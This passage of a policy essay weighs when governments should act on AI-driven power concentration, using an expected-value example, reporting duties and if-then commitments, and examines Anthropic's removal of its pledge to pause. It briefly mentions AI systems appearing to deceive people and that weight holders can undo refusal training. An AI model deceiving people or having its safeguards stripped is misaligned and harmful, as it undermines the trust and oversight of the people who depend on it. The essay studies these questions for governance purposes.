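Suppose the observation in the example appears with probability 0.6 if the harm is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. The government has seen it once, so the probability of harm is 5.8%, and acting now has a net benefit of 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. It could instead wait for a second, independent observation, which will appear with probability 0.22. If it appears, the probability of harm rises to 15.5% and acting has a net benefit of 3.66. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 3.0% and acting is no longer worthwhile, so the government doesn't act and the net benefit is zero. The expected net benefit of waiting is therefore 0.22 × 3.66, or about 0.82.

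| Choice after the first observation | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Act now | 0.73 |
| Wait, with the response still preventing 30% of the loss | 0.82 |
| Wait, with the response preventing only 25% by then | 0.64 |
| Wait, with a 20% chance that no response will be possible | 0.65 |

Waiting for clearer evidence is slightly better than acting now if the delay doesn't make the response less effective. Acting now is better if the delay would cut the share of the loss prevented from 30% to below about 27.5%, or if there is more than about a 10% chance that the government will lose its ability to respond. A software-driven acceleration could easily weaken the response that much within months. A slow rise in market share probably wouldn't, so a government can more safely wait for evidence about that.

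The calculation also assumes that the second observation will be as informative as the first. If it would mostly repeat the first, the government would learn little by waiting and should decide now.

### Cheap steps that can be undone

While the evidence is still unclear, a government can take steps short of a full response, such as requiring developers to report how much of their research is done by AI and who has access to their strongest models.

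The same example gives a rough value for such reports. At the original 2%, a government without reports never sees the warning and never acts. With reports, it sees the warning in about 21% of cases, and acting then has a net benefit of 0.73. The average gain is about 0.15, so a reporting duty is worthwhile if it costs less than that, which is about a seventh of the cost of the full response.

Williams and Freund mention in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that California already requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety and security reports. A regulator could add questions to these reports about unrecorded use of unrestricted models.

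Another possible first step is to widen access by letting universities, auditors and competitors use a withheld model through an API. The developer could end that access if somebody abused it. Publishing the weights would spread the capability further, but nobody could take them back. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that people with a model's weights may also be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

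Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technical options open, proceeding in small steps, and preferring low fixed costs when nobody knows how much a mistake would cost. He identified four signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, and a frontier data centre has all four. Requiring audits as a condition of building a data centre would therefore be easier than imposing them on a finished site whose owner has billions of dollars at stake.

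His approach has an important limit here, because he thought that learning by trial and error needs interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto". Genus and Stirling add that he doesn't explain how people left out of a decision would gain any influence over it. Small steps work only while someone still has enough power to insist on the next one. Reports can also become an excuse for delay if nobody has decided what they should lead to.

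### Deciding in advance

One way to avoid acting too late is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls such agreements if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay its work. In his main example, a model can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may not release the model until determined users reliably fail to get that help, and may not even store it until terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

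People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can accept the same commitment, because those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards to start soon, while those who never expect it think they will have to do little more than testing. Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests show the capability is near. Developers' tests usually cover easier tasks than the one people fear, so they are better at showing that a model is far from a threshold than that it has crossed one.

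A trigger for acting on AI power concentration could be based on the pace of research. For example, if auditors found that one developer had progressed twice as fast as its nearest rival for two consecutive quarters, the law could give them access within 30 days to its internal models and to records of who uses them. Agreeing on this beforehand would save time and argument, because the law would already be in force when the warning came.

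The most practical objection is that false alarms erode trust. In the example, the first observation would appear in 208 of 1,000 possible worlds, and the harm would be coming in only 12 of those. The government would be right to act in all 208, but in 196 its critics could later say that nothing would have happened anyway. Earlier false alarms about a Japanese attack made America less alert before Pearl Harbor. If each false alarm did further damage worth 0.8, perhaps because officials would respond more slowly to the next alarm, the response would no longer be worthwhile. An inspection is therefore a better first response than a shutdown, because an unnecessary inspection wastes only some of the auditors' and the company's time.

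A published trigger also shows developers what to avoid. A company could keep its measured pace just below twice its rival's, or move some of its research to a partner. Secret triggers would be harder to evade, but nobody could check that the government applied them fairly. A compromise is to publish the main trigger and let auditors investigate near misses at times they choose.

People may also ignore a trigger when it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if people had written commitments in 2020, some of what AI has since done or nearly done, such as appearing to deceive people, would have justified a pause. But nobody made those commitments, and they are easy to choose in hindsight, so a company that did make one is a better test.

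### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge to pause.

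The less demanding parts of the policy had worked. In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It introduced stricter safeguards, including better filters for dangerous requests, and has kept them since.

But the company didn't get the clear evidence it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case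 for action.

The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by the man who led the rewrite, says that the next set of safeguards would have required protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. This is a notable admission from an employee, but it also supports the change he wanted.

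People disagree about how firm the pledge was. Williams and Freund note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, while the second allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Yet a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think such promises from AI companies are worthless.

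Williams and Freund also disagree with Karnofsky about what a pause would have achieved. They think it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky expects that most people would have seen a pause by one company as a false alarm, and that some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still think the change makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

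The pledge lasted 29 months, and Anthropic removed it before anything had triggered a pause. The company saw that the next threshold could be very burdensome and changed the rules before reaching it. This is only one case, but it suggests that voluntary commitments hold while they are fairly easy to keep and are least reliable when they are hardest to keep. A law is harder for a company to rewrite, but governments can repeal or waive laws, and they may fear falling behind other states just as companies fear falling behind their competitors.

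Part of the old pledge survives, and it applies to something close to the single-leader scenario. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic would delay development as needed if it had, or would soon have, a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt controls to stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on how a model may be used, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

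A "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below two. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

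Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed that threshold and whether its lead is significant. An outside body with access to several companies' internal figures, as METR has had, would be better able to judge both.
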